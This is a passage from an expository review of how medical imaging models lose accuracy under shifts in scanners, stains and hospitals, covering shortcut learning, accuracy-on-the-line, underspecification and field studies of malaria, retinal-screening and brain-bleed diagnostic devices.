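Microscope slides allow cleaner experiments because a laboratory can scan the same piece of tissue repeatedly. To make a slide, technicians preserve the tissue with a chemical fixative, cut it into slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and dye them. They usually use haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei bluish purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. A scanner then photographs the slide. Slice thickness, the fixative and the batch of dye all affect the colours, and scanners differ in colour response, sharpness and image compression. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* explains that a model can use these differences as a shortcut when they correlate with the diagnosis in its training data.

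Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, became a standard demonstration of the problem. The slides differ visibly between hospitals, and *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes image tiles from one centre as markedly more purple than those from another. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to spot tumour tissue on slides from three of the hospitals. The networks' average accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from those three hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital they had never seen. The team chose that hospital for the test because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the 23-point drop is closer to a bad case than a typical one. The result also doesn't show whether the dye, the scanner or the patients caused the drop.

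*Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested how well models find dividing cells when the scanner changes, using images of 200 breast tumours from four scanners. Models had an average F1 score of 0.683 when trained on images from the scanner they were tested on, and 0.325 when trained on images from a single other scanner. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect system scores 1. However, each scanner had its own set of tumours, so the patients changed along with the scanner. Aubreville also tried to predict the drop in F1 with a practical version of the divergence d from Ben-David's bound, but it did not track the drop.

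Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) best isolated the effect of the scanner, in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned each of 384 breast-cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines. The tissue, the stain and the correct answer stayed the same, so this was a pure covariate shift. They compared 14 networks, 13 of them pathology foundation models. Such a model learns from a huge number of slide images, mostly without diagnoses, to turn an image of a small tile of tissue into a list of numbers. Developers then train a much smaller classifier on those numbers for each medical task. In this study, the classifiers were trained on American slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three markers that guide treatment.

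On most tasks AUROC hardly changed between scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted systematically, so a fixed threshold would give different sensitivity and specificity on different machines. Thiringer and colleagues also measured how often a classifier gave the same slide the same label on all five scanners, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 across models and tasks. Two scanners of the same make and model produced nearly identical results, which is good evidence that the machines caused the differences.

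The study contains another case of consistency without accuracy. On a marker for which only 8.8% of patients were positive, a network trained on everyday photographs gave consistent predictions across scanners despite a poor AUROC. The researchers think it probably predicted negative for most patients, since that was the majority answer.

Changing a model's threshold can improve its performance on a new scanner. In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) trained small networks to copy a large foundation model's judgements about dividing cells, holding out each of three scanners in turn for testing. One large model had an F1 of 0.814 on the unseen scanner. A small network trained to copy it reached only 0.725, hardly better than the 0.711 of a similar network trained on expert labels alone, even though copying had improved its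 AUROC. Shifting all the small network's scores by one fixed amount, which is equivalent to moving its threshold, raised its F1 to 0.762. This was as high as the F1 from a threshold chosen using labelled images from the new scanner. The shift was estimated without labels, by comparing the small network's outputs with the large model's, and five images were nearly enough.

So part of the loss came only from a misplaced threshold, but fixing it depended on the large model working well enough on the new scanner. Methods that didn't use the large model performed badly when they assumed the wrong kind of shift. On one scanner, the small network flagged 21% of the cells, although 35% were dividing. Methods that assume a prevalence shift attributed the low scores to a lack of dividing cells. They estimated that only 4% to 9% of the cells were dividing, and F1 fell to between 0.52 and 0.55. This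 is the same problem as in the example of the 270 flags, but on real slides. Assuming instead that the share of dividing cells stays the same worked well for this network until Gao and colleagues changed that share.

Stain is harder to isolate, because nobody can stain the same slice afresh in 30 laboratories. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 30 neighbouring slices from each of 14 tumours, all of different types. They sent one slice per tumour to each of 30 hospital laboratories in the British health service for staining, then scanned the slides on three machines. Overall, they judged that several foundation models showed "encouraging robustness" to changes of stain and scanner.

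In a less controlled test that is closer to practice, they also trained classifiers on slides from one specialist hospital and tested them on slides stained at many hospitals, all scanned on one make of scanner. Average accuracy across the 14 diagnoses fell from 93.9% to 84.2% with the foundation model UNI-v2, and from 82.1% to 46.6% with an older type of network. Adding 121 slides from the wider group to the training data significantly improved four of the seven models. The patients differed between the two test sets, so stain may not explain the whole fall. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, note that evaluations rarely link a loss of performance to a measurable property of the stain. Their protocol digitally shifts images towards known staining conditions so that testers can make that link.

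### How a model can learn the hospital instead of the disease

A shift in colour can raise or lower a model's scores even if the model has learned the right signs of disease. Two studies of chest X-rays found a different fault, in which models learned to recognise the source of an image and used it as a clue to the diagnosis.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana hospital network. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Ranking the combined Mount Sinai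 and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network identified which of those two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

These figures show that the shortcut was available. To test whether the model used it, the team resampled the images so that the two training hospitals differed only in their pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the model's score on the internal test rose, but its score in Indiana did not. Only the difference in pneumonia rates had changed, so it must have caused the higher internal score, which means the in-distribution test rewarded the model for using the shortcut.

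*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined a more extreme version. Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so source and diagnosis matched almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two datasets of this kind. AUROC was close to 1 on new images from the same dataset but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 on the other dataset. Tools that identify influential pixels highlighted the lungs, but also lettering, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Editing those features by hand changed the networks' scores. The second dataset drew both groups of patients from one region of Spain, which should have made shortcuts harder to learn, but the network trained on it still learned some.

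The outputs of pathology foundation models still contain information about which hospital a tissue sample came from, even though the models are trained mostly without diagnoses and so have no diagnostic label to link to the hospital. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 tissue patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. Using one model's output, a simple classifier correctly identified the centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83% of the time.

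The team then examined which images each model treats as similar. For every patch, they found the 50 closest patches, counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its medical centre, and divided the first total by the second. A ratio above 1 means that cancer type affects similarity more than the centre does. Nine of the ten models scored below 1, and Virchow2 scored 1.2.

A model can encode which hospital a patch came from without causing harm if the classifier built on it ignores that information. De Jong and colleagues therefore examined the errors of a classifier that labels each patch by its nearest neighbours. If the hospital had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours behind a wrong label would come from the patch's own hospital. For the worst model, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours came from there. This classifier relies directly on similarity,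 so a more selective one might make fewer such errors.

Later tests of more models had similar results. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on data from 34 centres and found weaknesses in all of them, with large differences between models. Using a more robust model and correcting its outputs afterwards greatly reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but did not remove it. It is less clear whether larger training sets help. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), robustness rose with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69), but Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between robustness and training data, model size or model age when only the scanner changed. More scans from the same few laboratories may teach a model little about other laboratories. One remedy under development is to train models on matched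 tiles of tissue under several stains and scanners, so that they learn to give the same output for the same tissue (*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, 2026).

### Causes, but not frequencies

The best of these experiments establish why a model's results changed. If the same slide gets a different label on a different scanner, the scanner is responsible. If a model's internal test score rises only because the difference in pneumonia rates between two hospitals has grown, the model is using the hospital to predict pneumonia. The cause of a drop in accuracy at a real clinic can rarely be established so firmly, because the camera, the patients and the grading all change together.

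The drawback of that control is that the researchers choose the shift. Koh and colleagues tested on the most distinctive of five hospitals, and Zech and colleagues set a tenfold difference in disease rates. Thiringer and colleagues included a pair of scanners so similar that the change hardly mattered. Averaging such results would not give the performance loss a typical clinic should expect. That loss depends both on how much harm unfamiliar equipment does, which an experiment can measure, and on how many clinics have such equipment, which requires a survey.

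Some other changes in a clinic could also make the loss worse or partly cancel it. Staff may retake a poor picture, or a second test may catch what the first one missed. Because models respond so differently to the same change, a result for one model is weak evidence about another, unless higher scores in the old setting tend to go with higher scores in the new one across many models.

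## Whether a model's test score predicts its score elsewhere

A team choosing between two models usually takes the one with the higher test score. To find out whether this works when the model will be used somewhere new, researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and test each one in two settings.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted accuracy on a shifted test against accuracy on the original test for more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of the test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores. For 162 models trained on older satellite pictures and tested on later ones, it accounted for 98.4%. In further experiments,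 changing a model's size, stopping its training early or cutting its training data to 1% moved it along the line but not off it.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy with its probit, written Φ⁻¹, which is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The fitted line is then

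Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

In one of their simulations a was 0.7 and b was close to zero, which gives these forecasts:

| Old accuracy | Forecast of new accuracy | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 |

Every model scores lower in the new setting, but their ranking stays the same. A clinic choosing between the first two should take the one that scored 95%, but should expect it to score 87.5%. Working out a and b requires testing several models on cases from the new setting whose correct answers are known, because neither number can be worked out from the old scores alone.

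A short calculation shows how such a line can arise. Picture healthy and diseased cases as two round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, with centres at −μ and μ and spread σ. A classifier that measures each case along one direction, θ (of length 1), is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now suppose the new setting moves the diseased centre to αμ + βΔ and the healthy one to its mirror image, where Δ is a random direction, and changes the spread to γσ. Then

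Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + βθ·Δ/(γσ).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the last term nearly vanishes and all the classifiers fall on one line with slope α/γ. In effect, the new setting makes the signs of disease fainter or noisier for every model. The argument fails if Δ is related to what a classifier has learned, as when a different camera changes the tint a model relies on.

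The same theory predicts that the line will fit less closely when the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to small pictures of everyday objects. The line accounted for only 44% of the variation with ordinary noise, but 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.

Models trained differently may follow different lines. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet lay on a different line from networks trained only on the wildlife photographs, and the line for the second group accounted for just 54% of the variation. Researchers have observed the regularity for particular shifts and families of models. Unlike the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, it can give a precise forecast, but nothing guarantees that it will hold at the next clinic.

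### Same recipe, different seed

One exception that Miller and colleagues found was Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides whose colours vary between hospitals. Models with about 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, but training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced it. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that four common networks trained on the same collection had an AUROC 7% lower on average at the held-out hospital. If individual models vary as widely as Miller and colleagues found, that average is a poor prediction of how much any one model's score will drop.

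Some of this variation comes from chance in training. A number called the random seed determines the model's initial parameter values and the order of the training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, used the seed to detect underspecification. They trained several copies of a model on the same data with the same settings, changed only the seed, and confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on a held-out test. Then they ran stress tests, which use cases that differ from the development data in some chosen way. One stress test for diabetic retinopathy used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the copies' scores differed more than they had on the held-out test. The team also found underspecification in language processing, in predicting patients' risks from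 health records and in genomics.

As with the lesion and tint rules, more photographs from the old cameras would not have shown a developer which copy to choose. A company that trains with one seed and sells the result is partly relying on luck for how well the model works on other cameras. Better training data may not be enough to prevent this, because, as Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* points out, behaviour in use can differ between training runs even after developers have dealt with poorly chosen data and badly framed tasks. A field study also tests only one copy, so its result is weaker evidence about a later version, even one trained in the same way.

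### When the better score belongs to the worse model

Underspecification makes a model's score on the original test uninformative about its score elsewhere, but a higher score on the first can also go with a lower score on the second. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that were already trained to find tumours on the Camelyon17 slides and differed in their seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, classifiers that did better at the original hospitals did worse at the new one. The length of training mattered much more than the seed.

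Scores at the original hospitals fell in a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. The scores of these classifiers covered a much wider range. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the original ones, then fell. When the team plotted only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes of training and put all ten networks on one chart, the falling pattern disappeared and the points formed a vertical strip. They believe earlier researchers missed the pattern because they compared too few kinds of model. Researchers who keep only the models with the best scores at the original hospitals cannot find it.

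They describe five patterns and suggest, informally, that the size of the shift helps to determine which one appears:

| Pattern across models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both scores rise together | A mild shift |
| Similar old scores, widely spread new ones | Underspecification |
| No clear trend | Underspecification in a task that is also hard to learn |
| New score falls as the old one rises | Training favours features that mislead in the new setting |
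| All new scores are poor | A severe shift, with little that carries over |

The clearest falling pattern, in which models with higher test scores scored lower elsewhere, came from a seldom-used training method that changed only the last layer. But Teney and colleagues also found falling patterns with ordinary methods on four of five other datasets. They say it is hard to estimate how common the problem is.

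Wrong labels in the training data can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which they had created a misleading link between the region and the correct answer. With clean labels, networks that scored higher on the original data also scored higher on the new data, despite the misleading link. The team then corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every picture, including the mislabelled ones. Now the networks that scored higher on the original data scored lower on the new data. Stopping the training sooner kept the correlation positive, though weaker than with clean labels.

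A network can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of that particular image, and those details change in a new setting. In a simulation with some wrong labels, enlarging the training set raised accuracy in the old setting but lowered it in the new one, because there were more errors to memorise. Medical labels also contain errors. Individual retinal specialists missed roughly a fifth of the cases that their consensus identified. The satellite experiment had far more label noise than that, so its result may exaggerate the danger for medicine.

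### Whether the benchmarks are too easy

A strong correlation between models' scores on old and new tests may reflect the test sets more than the models. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that makes shortcuts harmful, so a model can use every shortcut in its training data and still do well on the new test. They derive conditions under which a shift does expose reliance on shortcuts, and show that old and new scores should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Most of the benchmarks they examined had such a correlation.

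Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. X-rays of this condition often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. If two hospitals supplied mainly X-rays of treated patients, such a model could score well at both, and plotting many models' scores at one hospital against their scores at the other might well produce a clean line.

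The line relating a model's test score to its score elsewhere is still useful in a clinic if the shift there is as mild as those in the benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and their colleagues want researchers to prioritize benchmarks without such a line, which makes sense for studying shortcuts. But a survey based only on those benchmarks would make ordinary test scores look less useful than they are.

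Even when models that score higher on the original data generally score higher on new data, the reverse can be true for a group of the new patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the original four collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. An algorithm then searched the fifth collection for a large subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

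An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose that on 77 of every 100 patients, model A is 70% accurate and model B is 72% accurate, while on the other 23, A is 90% accurate and B is 60% accurate. Overall, A is about 75% accurate and B about 69%.

Because the algorithm was looking for a negative correlation, it could have picked out noise. To guard against this, the team chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero for the images that models most often got wrong. The selected X-rays also shared medical features. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung, or with an enlarged central chest.

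Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. This claim is stronger than the study supports, because the percentages match the largest subsets in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. With a correlation that weak, the top model on the old test need not rank near the bottom on the new data. The finding does mean that a hospital should check scores for separate groups of patients before it relies on a good average.

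### Two networks that changed places

One chest X-ray study reports a reversal between two standard networks. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on 191,027 images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system. The AUROCs, with 95% intervals, were as follows:

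| Condition and network | CheXpert, 202 images | MIMIC-CXR, at least 1,700 images |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, DenseNet | 0.935 (0.872 to 0.989) | 0.810 (0.763 to 0.852) |
| Collapsed lung, ResNet | 0.914 (0.809 to 0.989) | 0.836 (0.795 to 0.875) |
| Fluid around the lung, DenseNet | 0.926 (0.889 to 0.959) | 0.853 (0.835 to 0.871) |
| Fluid around the lung, ResNet | 0.932 (0.897 to 0.963) | 0.855 (0.837 to 0.873) |

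DenseNet scored higher than ResNet on collapsed lung at Stanford but lower at the other hospital. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the image regions that influenced each network. DenseNet's maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases of collapsed lung that it confidently got right, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suspect that it had learned where collapsed lungs tend to appear in the Stanford images. ResNet's maps were more varied, and it had four confident false alarms.

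The reversal is weakly supported. The two networks' intervals overlap widely at both hospitals, and the 202 Stanford images were also used to choose the best version of each network, which slightly inflates those scores. Each network was a single trained model, so a different seed might have changed the order. On a small group of 147 images from the second hospital, with 20 cases of collapsed lung, DenseNet was ahead again. For fluid around the lung, the two were almost level on the full test sets from both hospitals. The fall in performance on that condition is much better supported than the reversal, because for both networks the intervals at the two hospitals do not overlap.

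### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

A clinic usually has plenty of new images before it has diagnoses for them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate a model's accuracy on such images without the diagnoses. The method measures how often many pairs of neural networks give the same answer, first on old images and then on new ones. When accuracy on new images follows a line when plotted against accuracy on old ones, agreement tends to follow a line too, with nearly the same slope and offset. The clinic can therefore estimate the slope and offset from agreement and apply them to a model's accuracy on old images to estimate its accuracy on new ones.

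For example, suppose that pairs of models agreeing on 90% of old images agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs agreeing on 95% of old images agree on 87% of new ones. On the probit scale, this gives a slope of 0.78 and an offset of −0.16. A model that is 97% accurate on the old images should then be about 90% accurate on the new ones. The paper reports that this method outperformed earlier ones. A team can also use unlabelled images to check whether agreement follows a line. The paper does not claim that the pattern is universal.

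The check will not detect an error that all the models share. If every network in the earlier toy case had learned the tint rule, they would agree on every photograph from both cameras. The check would forecast no loss of accuracy, even though half their answers on the new camera would be wrong. The impossibility theorems for learning without labels from the new setting imply that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable.

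The confidence cut-off of Garg and colleagues worked well on mild shifts but poorly on unfamiliar subtypes. The method sets the cut-off on old data so that there are as many wrong answers above it as right answers below it, and these two sources of error in the estimate cancel out. If a new camera leads the model to make more mistakes with confidence above the cut-off, the errors no longer cancel, and the estimate is too high.

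Confident mistakes are common in practice. In the chest X-ray study, ResNet's average confidence in its wrong answers about collapsed lung was 83% at the second hospital. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated both networks on the Stanford images, a standard remedy for misleading confidence scores. This raised average confidence in wrong answers at the second hospital for both networks and both conditions.

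Another option is to measure how much the new images differ from the old ones. *Distance metrics predict out of distribution performance of AI oncology models* (2025) compares the features that networks compute for images from different devices, and finds that average AUROC falls as the distance from the original device grows. Distance may help to flag a device that needs testing, but it does not reliably predict performance. Aubreville's measure of difference between scanners did not track how much worse models became at finding dividing cells. When Salaudeen, Zhang and their colleagues selected the new images farthest from the old ones, the usual positive correlation between models' scores on old and new images often remained. Selecting by distance therefore did not isolate the cases on which the better models did worse. It can miss such cases because an image can look ordinary and still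 contain a shortcut that points to the wrong answer.

### When to prefer the higher score

A higher test score is a good reason to prefer a model when several models of the same kind have already kept their ranking under a similar shift. Miller and colleagues found that when models' scores before and after one shift fell along a line, they often did so for related shifts too, so results from three clinics with new cameras are relevant to a fourth. The lead also has to be larger than the differences produced by sampling and by changing the random seed, which a lead of two points on 202 images is not. If the models had different training data, or if one gained its last few points through much longer training, the original test score deserves less weight.

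Without such evidence, a small local comparison is more useful than a large lead on the old test. Suppose two models disagree about 15% of a clinic's patients, and one is right in two thirds of those cases, which makes it five percentage points more accurate overall. A random sample of about 460 patients has an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Doctors would need to establish the diagnosis only for the 70 or so patients on whom the models disagree, because two models that give the same yes-or-no answer are either both right or both wrong. This comparison can identify the better model for that clinic, but it can't show whether that model is good enough, since both could be wrong about many of the patients on whom they agree.

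## Accuracy studies of diagnostic devices at new sites

When a hospital buys a diagnostic device, the maker has already chosen the neural network, the operating threshold and often the camera or microscope. Accuracy studies run the device on new patients and compare its results with a reference standard.

### A malaria microscope in eleven countries

The EasyScan GO is an automated microscope that looks for malaria parasites in blood. A technician spreads a drop of blood on a glass slide as a "thick film", which packs many cells into a small area, and stains it. The device photographs the film, and a neural network judges whether each suspicious object is a parasite. Specks of dirt and dye can resemble parasites, so the developers allowed for some false detections on every slide by having the device report malaria only if the number of suspected parasites per white blood cell exceeds a fixed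 noise threshold.

Horning, Delahunt and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a fully‐automated system*, tested the device with an exam that the World Health Organization (WHO) designed for human microscopists. The exam has 55 slides and grades three skills from Level 1 (expert) to Level 4. They tested detection on 20 slides without parasites and 15 with them. The device classified 33 of the 35 correctly (94.3%), above the 90% required for Level 1. Both errors were missed light infections. The device also reached Level 1 for counting parasites, but only Level 2 for identifying the species.

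In *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*, Das, Vongpromek and colleagues (2022) tested the same software version on 2,250 slides from 11 countries. Expert microscopists at each site supplied the reference standard, and none of the slides had been used in development. The developers had set the threshold beforehand, aiming for 90% specificity on slides from the sites that supplied training data. The last two columns below convert specificity into false alarms.

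| Sites | Infected slides | Uninfected slides | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | False alarms at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 929 | 1,223 | 91.1% | 75.6% | 298 | 122 |
| Better slide quality | 585 | 879 | 89.1% | 85.1% | 131 | 88 |
| Poorer slide quality | 344 | 344 | 94.2% | 51.5% | 167 | 34 |

These counts leave out 98 slides on which the device gave no valid result. At the same rates, the device would raise about 313 false alarms across all 1,281 uninfected slides, instead of the intended 128. The sites with poorer slides accounted for 28% of the uninfected slides but 56% of the false alarms.

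The exam slides must have been easier than the field slides, because luck is an unlikely explanation for the exam result. A device with the overall field specificity would call 20 uninfected slides in a row negative about 0.4% of the time, and one with the better sites' specificity would do so only 4% of the time. Horning and colleagues note that such slide sets are generally of high quality. They had also tuned the final diagnostic settings partly on 48 other slides from the same slide bank, so the exam was close to an in-distribution evaluation of the threshold.

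The two studies used slightly different set-ups, but the differences probably matter little for detection. In the exam, the device had an extra module for thin films, in which blood is spread one cell thick. The device uses that module to help identify the species, and relies only on the thick film to detect malaria. The exam also used about 400 fields of view per thick film, compared with 144 in the field study. When Horning and colleagues repeated the analysis with only 70 fields, no detection result changed.

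Das and colleagues blame the false alarms on artefacts. When slides have more dirt or badly mixed dye than the developers allowed for, the count of suspected parasites passes the noise threshold even if no parasites are present. Artefacts can also raise sensitivity, because the device can correctly label an infected slide positive after counting mostly dirt. If artefacts trigger an alarm as often on infected slides as on uninfected ones, whether or not the device also finds the parasites, then parasites alone would have triggered it on about 87% of infected slides at the better sites and 89% at the poorer ones. Most of the poorer sites' apparent advantage in sensitivity would then disappear.

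Overall sensitivity also depends on how heavy the infections are. The device detected 57% of infections with fewer than 200 parasites per microlitre of blood, 90% of those with 200 to 2,000, and at least 94% of heavier ones. Only about a tenth of the infected slides were in the lightest group. All participants had a recent fever. A survey of people without symptoms would probably include a larger share of light infections and find a lower overall sensitivity.

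The study enrolled roughly as many infected as uninfected people at many sites, so about 74% of the device's positive results were correct. At a clinic where 5% of patients have malaria, only 16% of positive results would be correct with the same sensitivity and specificity, and 9% with the lower specificity of the poorer sites.

Das and colleagues suggest resetting the noise threshold at each new site, using a small batch of local slides. This could remove many false alarms, but with a higher threshold the device would also miss more of the light infections, which it already detects least reliably.

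### Using an exam built for people

A short exam on clean slides works reasonably well for microscopists because examiners know that someone who can recognise a parasite on a clean slide can usually tell it from dirt on a messy one. The experts in the field study read the poor slides accurately, and Horning and colleagues describe one thin film that was too dark for the device but that a person could still interpret. The exam therefore has little need to include bad slides, but they were the condition that mattered most for the device.

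An exam that combines all errors into one score can also hide a high false-alarm rate. One WHO manual uses a single accuracy figure, and the device's field result of 82.3% earns Level 2. Another WHO manual, for research laboratories, grades the false-alarm rate separately and places any rate above 10% in Level 4, the lowest. The device's rate was 24%. Combining errors does less harm when false alarms are rare, as they were for the microscopists in an earlier trial in Peru that Das and colleagues cite. The microscopists' specificity was 100%, compared with 85% for an earlier version of the software.

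The exam is also small. If a device correctly clears all 20 uninfected slides, we can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate on similar slides is below about 14%. A perfect result therefore could not establish that the rate meets the developers' target of 10%, even for clean slides. A newer version of the exam lets candidates study 30% of the slides beforehand. A person may learn little from this beyond the format, but a developer who trained a device on those slides would spoil the test.

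Horning and colleagues recommend several such slide sets as well as field trials. The exam is still useful as a cheap first check, because a device that fails on clean slides is unlikely to do better on dirty ones. An exam to certify a machine would need many poor-quality slides from laboratories that supplied none of the machine's development data.

### Three retinal products in Chandigarh

In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues compared commercial products around Chandigarh in northern India before choosing one for a public clinic. Trained optometrists photographed 250 people with diabetes in a darkened room, using a portable camera without pupil-dilating drops. An ophthalmologist found retinopathy in 133 of the 484 readable eyes. Three products then analysed the same photographs, so differences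 in patients or cameras cannot explain the differences in the products' results.

Specificity ranged from 14% to 96% and sensitivity from 60% to 98%. (The paper's abstract gives the highest sensitivity as 80%, but the detailed results support 98%.) The product with the highest sensitivity had the lowest specificity. It flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, or 89%. Flagging 89% of eyes at random would catch about 89% of the diseased ones, so the product's results gave little information about which eyes were diseased. The team chose a product with 96% specificity that had missed almost a third of the diseased eyes.

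The maker spent four months changing the product, which included training it further. The team then used it on 343 patients at a health centre in another district and reported that its sensitivity for retinopathy had risen from 68.4% to 99.6%. The 99.6% figure is impossible given the paper's counts. Human graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the product found it in 124, so its sensitivity could not exceed 65.6% even if all 124 were correct.

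The figures make sense if someone treated "no disease" as the positive result when calculating them. The paper's percentages imply about 465 healthy eyes. If the product correctly flagged 122 diseased eyes and wrongly flagged two healthy ones, the counts reproduce all four published figures to within 0.2 percentage points, under different names:

| Published figure | Published name | What it measures for disease |
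|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | Sensitivity | Specificity: 463 of 465 healthy eyes cleared |
| 64.7% | Specificity | Sensitivity: 122 of 189 diseased eyes flagged |
| 87.4% | Positive predictive value | Share of cleared eyes that were healthy: 463 of 530 |
| 98.3% | Negative predictive value | Positive predictive value: 122 of 124 |

Sensitivity was 68% in the first phase and about 65% in the second, so the product missed about a third of diseased eyes both times. Specificity rose from 96% to nearly 100%. Duggal and colleagues credit extra training for a rise in sensitivity and suggest that cataracts caused a fall in specificity, but neither change happened.

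It did better on disease serious enough to refer, with a sensitivity of 78.9%, but it found macular oedema in only 9 of the 34 affected eyes. It also accepted photographs of 46 of the 50 eyes that graders called ungradable, including all 21 with cataracts.

Accuracy can also be poor when a clinic uses the camera that the maker specifies. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tests a Zeiss product sold for use on undilated photographs from one handheld camera, although its developers had trained the network on photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers took that camera from house to house at 20 sites across India. Across 20,489 eyes, the product detected 62.7% of those with referable disease, and 29.6% of the eyes it flagged as referable had such disease. The graders used every photograph of an eye, while the software was given only one view, which may account for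 part of the gap. Undilated pupils are unlikely to be the whole cause, because the same paper cites sensitivities of 88.9% and 92.1% for Google's retinal system on undilated eyes at two Indian clinics, though conditions there were easier than in people's homes.

### A cleared detector of bleeding in the brain

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a maker's evidence before clearing a diagnostic product for sale. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) compared one cleared product's results in use with the figures from its clearance. The product is designed to detect bleeding inside the skull on CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images. The study covered 48,208 scans from one year, of which 3,136 were labelled as showing a bleed.

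| | At clearance | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 81.5% |
| Specificity | 92.3% | 97.4% |
| Missed bleeds, on these scans | about 200 | about 580 |
| False alarms, on these scans | about 3,470 | about 1,170 |

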